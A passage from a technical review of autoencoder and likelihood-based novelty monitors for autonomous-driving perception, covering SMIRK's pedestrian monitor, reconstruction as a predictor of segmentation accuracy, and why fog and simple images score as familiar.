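The autoencoder receives the contents of the detected box, although the paper's step-by-step description mentions only an "image". The team first tried whole frames, which looked promising for nightfall and heavy fog, but that version could not reject small objects because their effect on the error was lost in the background. The team then tried three ways of cutting out the object, and stretching the contents of the box to the average proportions of a pedestrian worked best. The size of the autoencoder's compressed code is consistent with a cropped input. Borg and colleagues say the code is 96.66% smaller than the input, so the input must have about 30,700 values, whereas a full colour frame from SMIRK's camera has more than a million.

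Using the box lets the monitor pick up small objects, but only those the detector has already found, so it can cancel a detection but cannot recover a missed pedestrian. The monitor also loses most of its ability to detect that the car has left its design domain. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) argues that an autonomous vehicle must itself avoid operating outside that domain, but with SMIRK the driver is still responsible for this.

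The score also depends on how the box fits the pedestrian. If a pedestrian is partly outside the frame, stretching the box's contents can give an arm and a shoulder the proportions of a whole person. In the first of the two main tests, 16 of the 21 correct detections that the monitor rejected were of people at the edge of the image.

### "Once an anomaly, always an anomaly"

Once SMIRK rejects an object, it ignores that object in all later frames. The team justifies this rule by noting that the design domain allows only one object per scenario, so a rejection cannot carry over to a different object. The rule prevents SMIRK from rejecting a cone and then mistaking it for a pedestrian as the car approaches.

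The same is true of a person. Under the rule, one wrongly rejected frame means the car does not brake for that person at all, whereas without it the error would delay braking by only a tenth of a second, or one metre of travel at 10 metres a second. Because SMIRK brakes as soon as a detection passes, the first frame in which the detector finds a pedestrian largely decides the outcome.

On a real road, the rule would need reliable tracking of every object. At roadworks, for example, a worker may be standing next to a cone. If the system confused the two, it could reject the worker because it had already rejected the cone.

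### Cylinders, cones and a threshold

The novel objects were five plain shapes from the simulator's catalogue. The team used cylinders during development, spheres and cones in an internal test, and cubes and pyramids in a final verification led by engineers who had not worked on the model. Each of the three data sets also had different simulated people.

Most of the earlier monitors had thresholds based on ordinary data alone. Borg and colleagues instead set theirs near the value at which the monitor rejects as many validation images as there were known outliers. Those outliers were cylinders, which made up 0.23% of the development data. If cylinders made up the same share of the validation images, the threshold is based on only about 64 images of a single shape.

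At close range, the reconstruction error did not reliably separate even cylinders from people. The team attributed this to a lack of close-up training images and switched the monitor off for objects less than 10 m away. Within that distance, the car brakes for any detection that passes the simple rules.

### Errors with and without the monitor

A false detection is a box that does not match a real pedestrian closely enough, so the count includes some real pedestrians whose boxes were badly placed. A missed pedestrian is one that the detector did not find or the monitor rejected. The percentages are shares of all images in the given range.

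| | False detections within 80 m | Missed pedestrians within 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| Limit in the requirements | 0.1% | 7% |
| Internal test, detector alone | 444 (0.42%) | 173 (0.28%) |
| Internal test, with autoencoder | 13 (0.012%) | 193 (0.31%) |
| Verification, detector alone | 330 (0.21%) | 165 (0.18%) |
| Verification, with autoencoder | 23 (0.015%) | 2,927 (3.2%) |

(One table in the paper gives the last count as 2,972, but the totals add up only with 2,927.)

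The detector alone exceeds the limit on false detections in both tests, and adding the autoencoder brings them well below it. The monitor rejected all of the plain shapes. It removed almost no correct detections in the internal test, but in the verification test it removed 307 false detections within 80 m and 2,762 correct ones, or about nine correct detections for every false one.

Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK meets all its requirements, but one requirement is in doubt. It allows SMIRK to fail in at most 1% of sequences of five consecutive images, where failing means missing a pedestrian more than once. The results table uses a limit of 3% instead. In the verification, 0.13% of sequences failed with the detector alone and 2.3% with the autoencoder added. The complete system is therefore within the table's limit, but the autoencoder makes it fail the requirement as written.

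### The construction worker

The paper breaks the verification results down by type of pedestrian. The autoencoder's training data contained three adults in casual or business clothes, and the internal test used two more adults dressed in similar styles. The verification used a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Of the 2,762 detections the monitor wrongly rejected, 2,546 (92%) were of the construction worker, 203 of the child and 13 of the businesswoman.

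All these rejections happened within 50 m. The child accounts for about a third of the images at that range. If the worker does too, the monitor rejected 8% to 9% of the worker's images there, which is above the 7% limit on misses. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they consider the most difficult group, but not for the worker. Yet under its requirements, SMIRK must recognise pedestrians whatever their appearance, and its design domain explicitly includes road workers.

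In a sense, the autoencoder met the safety case's requirement to reject input unlike the training data. The worker was unlike that data, probably because of the clothing. Reconstruction error cannot distinguish an unfamiliar person from an unfamiliar object, and here whether the car should brake depends on that difference.

At 70 km/h, a car reaches the four-second limit 78 m from a stationary pedestrian, so SMIRK would normally brake before the pedestrian comes within the range where the rejections occurred. Below 45 km/h, the first check takes place within 50 m, as it can at higher speeds if someone steps into the road late.

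Tests of the complete system did not reveal the problem. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 scenarios with pedestrians, although two still ended in a collision because the person was too close. It never braked in the 13 scenarios with plain shapes. Repeating the scenarios with small random changes gave the same verdicts. Only four of the 25 pedestrian scenarios involved the construction worker, however. A system that wrongly ignored one worker in twelve would pass four independent tests about 70% of the time.

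### When a false alarm cancels the brakes

The team decided to let an alarm suppress braking based on its hazard analysis. Missing a pedestrian is the more severe hazard, but the driver can still brake. Braking for no reason, which the team calls ghost braking, can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. This argument is reasonable for a system that only assists an attentive driver. It fails if the driver has come to rely on the system, and it does not apply to a car without a driver.

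In SMIRK, a false alarm from the monitor makes the emergency brake unavailable, so false alarms are safety failures too. This does not fit the usual way of judging monitors, in which unnecessary interventions count as a loss of availability and missed errors count against safety (*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, 2025).

The Clausthal test car stopped for the actor on the ground because its monitor raised an alarm. In SMIRK, a high reconstruction error would prevent the car from braking, even if the detector found a person in that position. SMIRK's requirements exclude people sitting or lying on the road, so this would not count as a failure.

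### Later work by the SMIRK researchers

Henriksson (2023), who designed SMIRK's outlier detection, evaluates monitors by the trade-off between risk and coverage in the doctoral thesis *Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning*. Coverage is the share of outputs that the monitor accepts, and risk is the error among those outputs. In one example with road images, reducing the risk to 0.05 meant discarding 38% of the output. SMIRK does very well by this measure. In the verification, the autoencoder accepted 98% of detections within 80 m and reduced the share of false ones from 0.22% to 0.015%. But the measure does not include the harm done by a rejection, and nearly all the rejected detections were real people.

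*Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle* (2023), by Henriksson and others, proposes a wider role for such monitors. The frequency of novel inputs can help developers decide whether the software is ready for release. Developers can also train on recorded novel inputs to extend the design domain. On the road, a series of novel inputs should be grounds for moving the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, such as a controlled stop. This is safer than SMIRK's rule because a single odd frame does not trigger a response, and the response is cautious.

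Some of the newer monitors from the same research community do not use reconstruction. *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2024) uses the Mahalanobis distance to reject doubtful pixels in road images. In *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring*, a master's thesis supervised at Volvo Cars, Chen and Wang (2025) monitored YOLOv5 in CARLA. They compared raw images with features from the network's hidden layers and chose to measure distances between features.

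### What the standards require

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions and, according to *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), requires independent safety mechanisms that detect a sufficient share of faults. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as a detector mistaking a cone for a pedestrian. Members of the SMIRK team argued in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* (2021) that applying ISO 21448 should lead to a requirement for a monitor on the neural network.

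ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds rules for AI in road vehicles. According to Hawkins (2025) in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, developers must define measures that reduce the risk from AI errors and argue that those measures are effective. They must also report any part of the input space where the system does not meet its requirements. The rejected construction worker would be a clear candidate for such a report. ISO/PAS 8800 does not prescribe autoencoders or any other type of monitor, and ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024) states that the document does not focus on the details of specific AI methods.

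Developers therefore have to justify their own error limits. In Hawkins's example of a system that recognises stop signs, they start with the number of missed signs they can accept per 1,000 miles and derive a detection rate of 95% of frames within 80 m. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already done this conversion. The SMIRK team took its required detection rate of 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance and based its 7% miss limit on earlier research. It checked that the system could meet these figures but did not derive them from an acceptable number of accidents.

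## Reconstruction quality as a predictor of segmentation accuracy on road images

SMIRK used its autoencoder to accept or reject one detection at a time. Löhdefink and colleagues, at the Technical University of Braunschweig and Volkswagen, used one for a slower and more general check. They wanted to estimate, without the correct labels, how accurately a segmentation network is labelling the road. They tested this on real images from three public data sets.

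### The accuracy to be predicted

The standard accuracy measure for segmentation is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, such as road or car, let TP be the number of pixels that the network correctly assigns to the class, FP the number it wrongly assigns to it and FN the number it misses. Then

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

If the network correctly labels 80 car pixels, misses 10 and labels 10 other pixels as car, the IoU for cars is 80/100, or 80%. The mIoU is the average over all classes, so a rare class such as bicycles counts as much as the road surface.

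Löhdefink and colleagues monitored ERFNet, a segmentation network designed to run in real time, and trained a separate autoencoder on the same images. The two networks share no layers. They reasoned that surroundings unlike those in the training images should degrade the output of both networks, so reconstruction quality and mIoU should fall together.

### Training against a discriminator

The autoencoder's design comes from image compression. In *Generative Adversarial Networks for Extreme Learned Image Compression*, Agustsson, Tschannen and colleagues (2018) trained an encoder and decoder together with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish real images from reconstructed ones. At very small file sizes, their decoder generates plausible details that the compressed code is too small to store.

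Löhdefink and colleagues dropped the parts that serve only compression and alternated between two training steps. In one, they hold the discriminator fixed and adjust the encoder and decoder to minimise

loss = (12/23) × squared error + (10/23) × feature difference + (1/23) × adversarial loss

The feature difference is the gap between the discriminator's internal activations for the original image and for the rebuilt one. The adversarial loss is low when the discriminator classifies the rebuilt image as real. In the other step, the autoencoder stays fixed while the discriminator learns to distinguish original images from rebuilt ones. The finished monitor needs only the encoder and decoder.

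This training favours sharp images, but the frame score is the PSNR, which depends only on squared error. The paper has no comparison with an autoencoder trained on squared error alone, so it is unclear whether the discriminator improves the monitor.

The group had already found that PSNR can be a poor guide to segmentation accuracy. In *GAN- vs. JPEG2000 Image Compression for Distributed Automotive Perception*, Löhdefink, Bär and colleagues (2019) heavily compressed road images and ran a segmentation network on the results. Images compressed with JPEG2000 had a PSNR of 34.0 dB and an mIoU of 46.0%, while those from an adversarially trained autoencoder had a lower PSNR of 27.7 dB but a higher mIoU of 50.4%. The 2020 monitor uses PSNR differently, since its segmentation network receives the original frame and the PSNR only indicates how familiar that frame is. Still, the earlier result rules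 out any fixed conversion from PSNR to segmentation accuracy.

### The earth mover's distance

Some frames are unusual even on a familiar road, so Löhdefink and colleagues score frames in batches. They store a histogram of the autoencoder's PSNR values on the training images, build a second one from current images, and measure the earth mover's distance between them. This distance is the least work needed to reshape one histogram into the other as if they were piles of earth, where work is the amount of earth moved times how far it moves.

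Suppose the bins are 1 dB wide and the frames are distributed like this:

| PSNR | Training frames | Current frames |
|---|---|---|
| 30 dB | 30% | 0% |
| 29 dB | 50% | 20% |
| 28 dB | 20% | 40% |
| 27 dB | 0% | 40% |

The 30 dB bin should end up empty, so its frames, 30% of the total, move down to 29 dB. That bin then holds 80% but should hold 20%, so 60% moves on to 28 dB. The 28 dB bin then holds 80% but should hold 40%, so 40% moves to 27 dB. Each step covers 1 dB, so the distance is 0.3 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.3 dB.

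The mean PSNR also falls by 1.3 dB in this example, from 29.1 to 27.8. The size of the change in the mean equals the distance whenever all the movement is in one direction, but not when some frames get better and others worse. For example, if every training frame scores 29 dB, and half the current frames score 27 dB and half 31 dB, the mean is unchanged but the distance is 2 dB.

### Results on three data sets

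The Cityscapes data set comes from several German cities, Berkeley DeepDrive from the United States, and KITTI from one German city and its surroundings. Löhdefink and colleagues trained an autoencoder and a segmentation network on 2,975 Cityscapes images, and a second such pair on 7,000 Berkeley images. They tested both pairs on all the data.

| Test images | Cityscapes-trained, PSNR | Cityscapes-trained, mIoU | Berkeley-trained, PSNR | Berkeley-trained, mIoU |
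|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, training | 29.55 dB | 81.2% | 25.18 dB | 45.5% |
| Cityscapes, validation | 28.24 dB | 66.7% | 25.13 dB | 43.9% |
| Berkeley, training | 21.01 dB | 23.1% | 25.87 dB | 53.8% |
| Berkeley, validation | 21.26 dB | 26.7% | 25.37 dB | 49.0% |
| KITTI | 20.13 dB | 51.1% | 22.10 dB | 44.1% |

The Cityscapes-trained pair provides the clearest support for the method. Between the Cityscapes and Berkeley validation images, PSNR falls by 7 dB (about a fivefold increase in squared error) and mIoU drops from 66.7% to 26.7%.

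KITTI does not follow the pattern of worse reconstruction going with worse segmentation. The Cityscapes-trained autoencoder reconstructs KITTI images worst, with six to seven times the squared error of the Cityscapes validation images, yet the segmentation network's mIoU on KITTI is 51.1%, almost twice its value on Berkeley. The data sets differ in camera and image size as well as location, and some of these differences may raise the autoencoder's error while hardly affecting the labels. Löhdefink and colleagues conclude that reconstruction is more sensitive than segmentation to such shifts.

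They summarise the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation, which compares every pair of test sets. If PSNR and mIoU put a pair in the same order, the pair is concordant; otherwise it is discordant. Without ties,

τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs

The five test sets form ten pairs. For the networks trained on Cityscapes, eight pairs are concordant and two are discordant, so τ is 0.6. For the Berkeley-trained networks, nine are concordant and one is discordant, so τ is 0.8.

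Five sets are very few for a correlation. By chance, 14 of the 120 possible orderings (12%) would give 0.6 or more, and five (4%) would give 0.8 or more. The sets are also not independent, because they come from only three sources and include the networks' training images. With just the two validation sets and KITTI, both correlations fall to 0.33, and the concordant pairs show only that each network does best on its own kind of data. Reconstruction quality puts the two unfamiliar sets in the wrong order for both networks, although their mIoU differs by only 0.2 percentage points for the Berkeley-trained network.

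### Familiar in one direction only

The Berkeley-trained autoencoder reconstructs Cityscapes images almost as well as its own validation images, at 25.1 dB against 25.4 dB. Its squared error is about 6% higher on Cityscapes, whereas the Cityscapes-trained autoencoder's error rises fivefold on Berkeley images. The segmentation networks show a similar asymmetry. The one trained on Cityscapes loses 40 percentage points on Berkeley, while the one trained on Berkeley loses only five on Cityscapes.

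This may be because the larger Berkeley training set covers much of what appears in Cityscapes, or because Cityscapes images are easier to rebuild. In either case, a good score means only that the network is probably doing about as well as it does on the dataset it was trained on, which may not be very well. On Cityscapes, the Berkeley-trained network's monitor detects almost nothing unusual, although the network reaches 43.9%, against 66.7% for the one trained on Cityscapes.

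### Where the distance is meant to hold

The figures reported by Löhdefink and colleagues show no advantage for the earth mover's distance over the mean PSNR, although they prefer it because they expect it to be more stable and less sensitive to single odd images. All eight distances between a training set and another test set match the fall in mean PSNR to within about 0.01 dB. One frame in 500 that scores 10 dB too low also shifts both measures by 0.02 dB.

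They limit the use of the distance to a "functional scope", which ends at twice the distance between the training and validation sets. The limit is 2.62 dB for the Cityscapes-trained autoencoder and 1.02 dB for the Berkeley-trained one. Within this scope, a larger distance should mean a larger loss of accuracy. Beyond it, the monitor should report a critical shift without estimating how bad it is.

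This leaves very little evidence inside the limit. For the Cityscapes-trained pair, only Cityscapes itself qualifies. For the Berkeley-trained pair, the Berkeley and Cityscapes sets qualify, and their order is correct. KITTI is far outside the limit at 3.77 dB, and accuracy there is 9.7 percentage points lower than on the training images. On the Cityscapes validation images, which are inside the limit at 0.74 dB, accuracy is 9.9 points lower. The monitor would therefore classify the loss on KITTI as critical and accept the loss on Cityscapes, although the two are nearly equal.

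### What a batch costs in time

The smallest histogram in the experiment, for KITTI, contains 200 images. A camera recording 30 frames a second captures that many in about seven seconds, but consecutive frames from one street would be far less varied than images from all over a city. *Improving Online Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation* (Klingner, Bär and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the same university, notes that nobody had shown that the autoencoder method works with only a few frames, "which would be necessary for online operation".

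Sämann and Gross (2023), in *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving*, measured how many frames a similar monitor needs. They froze a trained segmentation network and added a second decoder that rebuilds the image from the network's features. The training data were 2,392 simulated street images at dawn. New dawn images mostly scored 18 to 22 dB, while images from other seasons, weather and times of day scored 13 to 20 dB. Single frames between 18 and 20 dB could belong to either group, but averages over 50 frames separated the groups completely.

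The simulated camera records five frames a second, so a batch of 50 takes ten seconds, longer than the six seconds of warning reported for SelfOracle. A car at 50 km/h travels about 140 m in those ten seconds. Sämann and Gross expect a faster camera to shorten the wait, but its consecutive frames would be more alike, so averaging them would remove less variation. A moving average would give a new value with every frame but, like the running total in the Vanderbilt braking system, would respond late to a sudden change. Batches therefore suit lasting changes, such as nightfall or driving into another country, but not objects that appear suddenly on the road.

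Even for lasting changes, the score shows only whether the conditions are familiar. Sämann and Gross found that PSNR alone was not enough to deduce a frame's mIoU. mIoU rose very slightly with PSNR among the dawn images but fell among the others.

### Predicting accuracy image by image

The most direct follow-up on real road images weakens the link considerably. Bär, Klingner and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation by a Self-Supervised Image Reconstruction Decoder*, also added a reconstruction decoder to a frozen segmentation network, this time trained on Cityscapes. They then fitted a curve that converts the PSNR of one image into an estimate of its accuracy:

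predicted mIoU = θ₀ + θ₁ × PSNR + θ₂ × PSNR²

They fitted the three θ values using both ordinary images and copies disturbed to varying degrees, some with random noise and some with changes calculated to mislead the network. Across all these images, the Pearson correlation between PSNR and mIoU (1 for a perfect straight-line relation, 0 for none) was 0.85 with the best decoders. On the undisturbed Cityscapes images alone, it was between −0.01 and 0.24, depending on the decoder. On undisturbed KITTI images, it was between −0.43 and −0.29, so the images that the decoder rebuilt better tended to have less accurate labels.

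Bär and colleagues attribute the high overall correlation entirely to the varying strength of the disturbances. A stronger disturbance lowers both PSNR and mIoU, so the two correlate across the collection even though PSNR is a poor predictor of mIoU among images disturbed to the same degree. They do not consider the lack of correlation on clean images a problem, because a vehicle could ignore the estimate whenever the PSNR is high and assume that segmentation is working well.

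Their own results show that this assumption can fail. Images from Lindau had a slightly higher mean PSNR than images from Frankfurt and Münster (29.9 against 29.4 dB) but a lower mIoU (65.0% against 73.0%). The expected pattern did hold between data sets, with both PSNR (20.6 dB) and mIoU (39.5%) lower on the KITTI test images.

The predictions were off by an average of 10.1 percentage points for Cityscapes and 11.6 for KITTI. The KITTI error fell to 8.0 points after Bär and colleagues refitted the curve on 50 KITTI images and their disturbed copies. Most of the images behind these averages were disturbed, so the averages are weak evidence of how large the error would be in ordinary driving.

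Klingner and colleagues had earlier used depth as the signal. Their network also estimates depth from the camera image, and the monitor checks those estimates against lidar. In Bär and colleagues' comparison, this method had an average error of 12.2 points on a similar set of Cityscapes images and 6.0 on KITTI, where it had also trained on KITTI video. Unlike reconstruction, this method has an independent measurement to check against, but the vehicle needs a lidar sensor.

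Later work tied the monitor still more closely to the segmentation network. Bär, Kusuma and Fingscheidt (2023), in *Improvements to Image Reconstruction-Based Performance Prediction for Semantic Segmentation*, improved the predictions by changing how the two decoders share parameters and connections. They also found that the setup with the highest correlation did not always predict best. According to *LanePerf* (2025), a study of lane detection, methods that estimate segmentation accuracy without labels now typically train an auxiliary model on the main network's intermediate features.

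### Choosing a network by its autoencoder

Separate autoencoders are still useful for recognising which kind of data an image belongs to. In *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions*, Muralidhara, Schuster and Stricker (2025) train one autoencoder of about 142 kilobytes and one segmentation network for each set of driving conditions. Every autoencoder reconstructs each new image, and the segmentation network paired with the most accurate autoencoder labels it, much as Pomerleau's system chose between steering networks in the 1990s.

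This method was 100% accurate at distinguishing Cityscapes from a collection of real images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow, and 77% accurate at distinguishing among five simulated conditions, including day, night and fog. Identifying the source of an image in this way is easier than predicting mIoU, because only the order of the errors matters and each autoencoder has been trained on images from one of the possible sources.

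Choosing a segmentation network by average reconstruction error is less reliable for a place that matches none of the training sets. In Löhdefink and colleagues' results, the Berkeley-trained autoencoder reconstructs KITTI better than the Cityscapes-trained one, at 22.1 dB versus 20.1 dB. This method would therefore choose the Berkeley-trained segmentation network for KITTI, although it reaches 44.1% there and the Cityscapes-trained network reaches 51.1%.

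## Fog, darkness and other simple frames that score as familiar

In some of the earlier tests, such as the Yale group's with plain images of an indoor track, unfamiliar frames had lower reconstruction errors than ordinary ones. This is probably because a frame with little detail is easy to reconstruct, whatever it shows. Fog and darkness remove detail from the image while also making driving harder.

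### How fog lowers the error

A decoder that works from a small code tends to reproduce a patch's average brightness but lose its fine detail. If a patch's pixels alternate between 0.2 and 0.8 and the decoder returns a uniform 0.5, every pixel is off by 0.3 and the mean squared error is 0.09.

Fog blocks part of the light from the scene and adds scattered light of its own. In a standard model,

foggy value = t × clear value + (1 − t) × A

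where t is the share of the scene's light that reaches the camera and A is the brightness of the fog. With t = 0.5 and A = 0.9, the pixels in the example become 0.55 and 0.85. The decoder returns their average, 0.7, and every pixel is wrong by only 0.15. The squared error is 0.0225, a quarter of what it was.

The fog adds the same amount to every pixel in the patch, so subtracting the average removes it. The remaining differences shrink by a factor of t, and their squares by t². Darkness also shrinks these differences. If every pixel has a quarter of its daytime brightness, the error from lost detail falls to a sixteenth.

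Fog and darkness can also raise the error, because a decoder trained on daylight may be unable to produce the right average pixel value for a dark or milky patch. Whether the total error rises or falls depends on the network and its training data, so the same fog can trigger one monitor and not another.

### House numbers that outrank the training data

The best-known evidence for this bias concerns likelihood, which in a VAE depends partly on reconstruction error. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained several generative models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then scored images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. One of the models was Glow, a normalizing flow. This type of network transforms an image into a code of the same size and can reverse the process exactly,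 so the likelihood can be computed.

The results are in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the image. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

| Images scored by Glow | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test | 3.464 |
| House numbers | 2.389 |
| Constant colour | 0.589 |

Each image has 3,072 values, so the average house number scores about 3,300 bits better than the average new photograph of the kind Glow learned from. An image of a single colour scores best. VAEs and PixelCNN, a network that predicts an image one pixel at a time, also gave the house numbers higher likelihoods than the photographs. Averaging the likelihoods from five separately trained copies of Glow made almost no difference.

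Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect to variance. For a single pixel value x, suppose the model's log-likelihood peaks near the average m of the training data and falls away on both sides:

log p(x) ≈ log p(m) − c(x − m)²

with c positive. The average of log p(x) over any data set with the same mean is then log p(m) − c × variance, so the data set with less variance gets the higher likelihood, even if the model has never seen it. The two collections have similar means, and the house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. The approximation is crude, and the full derivation covers only a restricted type of flow, but it makes a prediction that can be tested. Moving pixel values towards mid-grey should raise an image's likelihood, and in the experiment it did. Fog does much the same thing to a road scene.

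The effect runs in one direction. A Glow network trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers. Xing, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning by Erasing*, found the same asymmetry in VAEs, where a model trained on complex images also captures simple data sets but not the reverse. This is awkward for a vehicle because ordinary daytime traffic is the complex data and fog is the simple data.

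### Subtracting the file size

In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) directly tested how image complexity affects likelihood. They started with images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks, until each image was a single colour. A Glow network trained on CIFAR-10 assigned the images higher likelihoods as they became simpler.

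They then measured complexity by losslessly compressing each image and counting the bits. Across all their data sets, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. File size alone would therefore have detected novel images about as accurately as the trained network did.

Their correction subtracts the compressed size L(x) from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

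S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Suppose an ordinary photograph takes 3.5 bits under the model and 4.5 bits in compressed form, while a plain novel image takes 1.5 and 1. The likelihood alone ranks the novel image as more familiar. Subtracting the compressed size from the model's figure gives −1 for the photograph and 0.5 for the novel image, which correctly ranks the novel image as less familiar. The compressor serves as a general-purpose model of images, and the score measures how much better or worse the trained network does than the compressor.

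The table shows the AUROC for Glow trained on CIFAR-10.

| Novel images | Likelihood alone | With file size subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| Faces | 0.621 | 0.863 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs of other things) | 0.582 | 0.736 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the ranking is mostly backwards. At 0.083, a random house number gets a higher novelty score than a random ordinary photograph in only 8% of pairs. Reversing the score would turn 0.083 into 0.917, but it would also turn the 1.000 for random noise into 0. A designer who does not know whether the next novelty will be simpler or more complex than the training data cannot know whether to reverse the score.

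### When the correction overshoots

The subtraction does not work on all datasets. Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, repeated it with a different compressor. For models trained on CIFAR-10, it again detected house numbers well, with an AUROC of 0.941, but the AUROC was only 0.528 on faces, against 0.863 in the original study, and 0.361 on living rooms. When they trained on house numbers and used CIFAR-10 as the novel data, the AUROC fell to 0.081, because the complex CIFAR-10 images now scored as familiar, the reverse of the original failure.

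Osada and colleagues get better results by keeping complexity as a separate variable. They record the complexity of each training image and the likelihood of its code, then fit a mixture of Gaussians to these pairs. An image counts as novel if its pair is unusual, either because the image is too simple or too complex, or because its code has an unusual likelihood for an image of that complexity. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the method had an AUROC of at least 0.83 on all 12 novel data sets. But with another flow, iResNet, the AUROC for one type of blocky noise was only 0.108.

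A simpler remedy is to treat unusually low errors as suspicious too. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, illustrate the reasoning with a Gaussian distribution over images, centred on a uniform grey. The grey image has the highest density, but random samples almost never look like it. With d values per image and a standard deviation of 1, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √d from the centre, or 55 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. Their test therefore flags inputs whose negative log-likelihood differs from the average on ordinary data in either direction:

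|−log p(x) − H| > ε

where H is that average and ε is the tolerance.

On a vehicle, a similar two-sided threshold on the reconstruction error could catch fog so thick that the frame is nearly blank. It cannot catch a frame whose simplicity lowers the error by about as much as its unfamiliarity raises it. Osada and colleagues found a similar problem when they applied a typicality test to the codes of a flow trained on CIFAR-10. The codes for images of house numbers lay about 55 from the centre, as did those for CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC was 0.479, close to chance.

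### The same bias in newer models

Diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images, have the same bias. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Goodier and Campbell, 2023) traces it mainly to the steps with little noise. Faint noise is easy to identify against a smooth background, so a simple image has a low loss at those steps even if it is novel. When a model trained on pictures of clothing was tested on handwritten digits, the digits had a lower loss than the clothing at low noise levels but a higher loss at high levels. Comparing the low-noise part of the loss with the total raised the AUROC from 0.784 to 1.000.

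Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, confirmed the bias in rectified flow, the technique behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3. The bias also occurs outside photography. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025), likelihoods ranked eight of nine sets of protein data correctly, but the ninth, which contained simple interactions, scored as familiar. Adding measurements of the path each input takes through the diffusion process corrected the error. For recordings of brain activity, *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) reports the highest likelihoods for flat signals. The equivalent on a vehicle is a camera that delivers a blank image.

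More varied or more difficult training data may not do much to stop simple frames from scoring as familiar. In *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, Lu, Hao and Chen (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by estimated density under several types of network and found the same order, from simple to complex, in nearly all of them. The exception was DINOv2, a network trained to extract features from much larger images, whose ranking hardly agreed with most of the others. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the low resolution of CIFAR-10. They also retrained Glow on only the image it had rated least likely, and the new ranking of the test images still had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.89 with the original. When they added a term for JPEG file size to Glow's score, following Serrà and colleagues, the ranking still closely followed simplicity.

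Other researchers are more optimistic about likelihood. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) argue that the problem is measuring it on pixels, not likelihood itself. A diffusion model's likelihoods work better when computed on features from another trained network. *Robust Outlier Detection by De-Biasing VAE Likelihoods* (2022) concludes that lightweight corrections are enough for VAEs.

Another method changes the image instead of the score. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection via Entropy Manipulation* (2026) describes adding noise to each input before scoring it, with more noise for inputs whose features are less similar to stored features of the training data. This makes unfamiliar inputs more complex, so they lose the high likelihood that simple images tend to get. But comparing features is already a way to detect novelty, so the method doesn't rely on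 likelihood alone.

### Entropy compensation for driving images

Feng and colleagues brought a correction of this kind to driving. They worked with nuScenes, which contains real street scenes, and Synthia, which contains simulated ones. Their measure of simplicity is image entropy. In its standard form it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with brightness level i. A frame of one uniform grey has an entropy of 0 bits, a frame divided equally between two levels has 1 bit, and one that uses 16 levels equally has 4.

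Fog lowered the entropy of the driving images, but rain barely changed it. This makes sense because fog squeezes brightness levels into a narrow range, while rain adds streaks and reflections but leaves most of the range in use. An entropy-based correction can therefore help with fog but has little effect on rain.

The method multiplies the reconstruction error by the ratio of a baseline entropy, taken from the training data, to the entropy of the current frame:

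corrected error = error × max(1, H_train / H_frame)

The baseline entropy is 5.364 for nuScenes and 4.657 for Synthia. A nuScenes frame with an entropy of 4.0 has a ratio of 5.364 / 4.0, or 1.34. Multiplying by this ratio raises an error of 0.030 to 0.040, which triggers an alarm if the threshold is 0.035. The original error would not. A frame with an entropy of 6.0 has a ratio of 0.89, but the multiplier is never less than 1, so its error stays the same.

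(The July 2021 preprint, which came out three months before the journal version, prints "min" where this formula has "max". That would leave the simple frame's error unchanged and reduce the error of the detailed one. The preprint's own text requires the maximum, because it describes compensating only frames whose entropy is below the baseline.)

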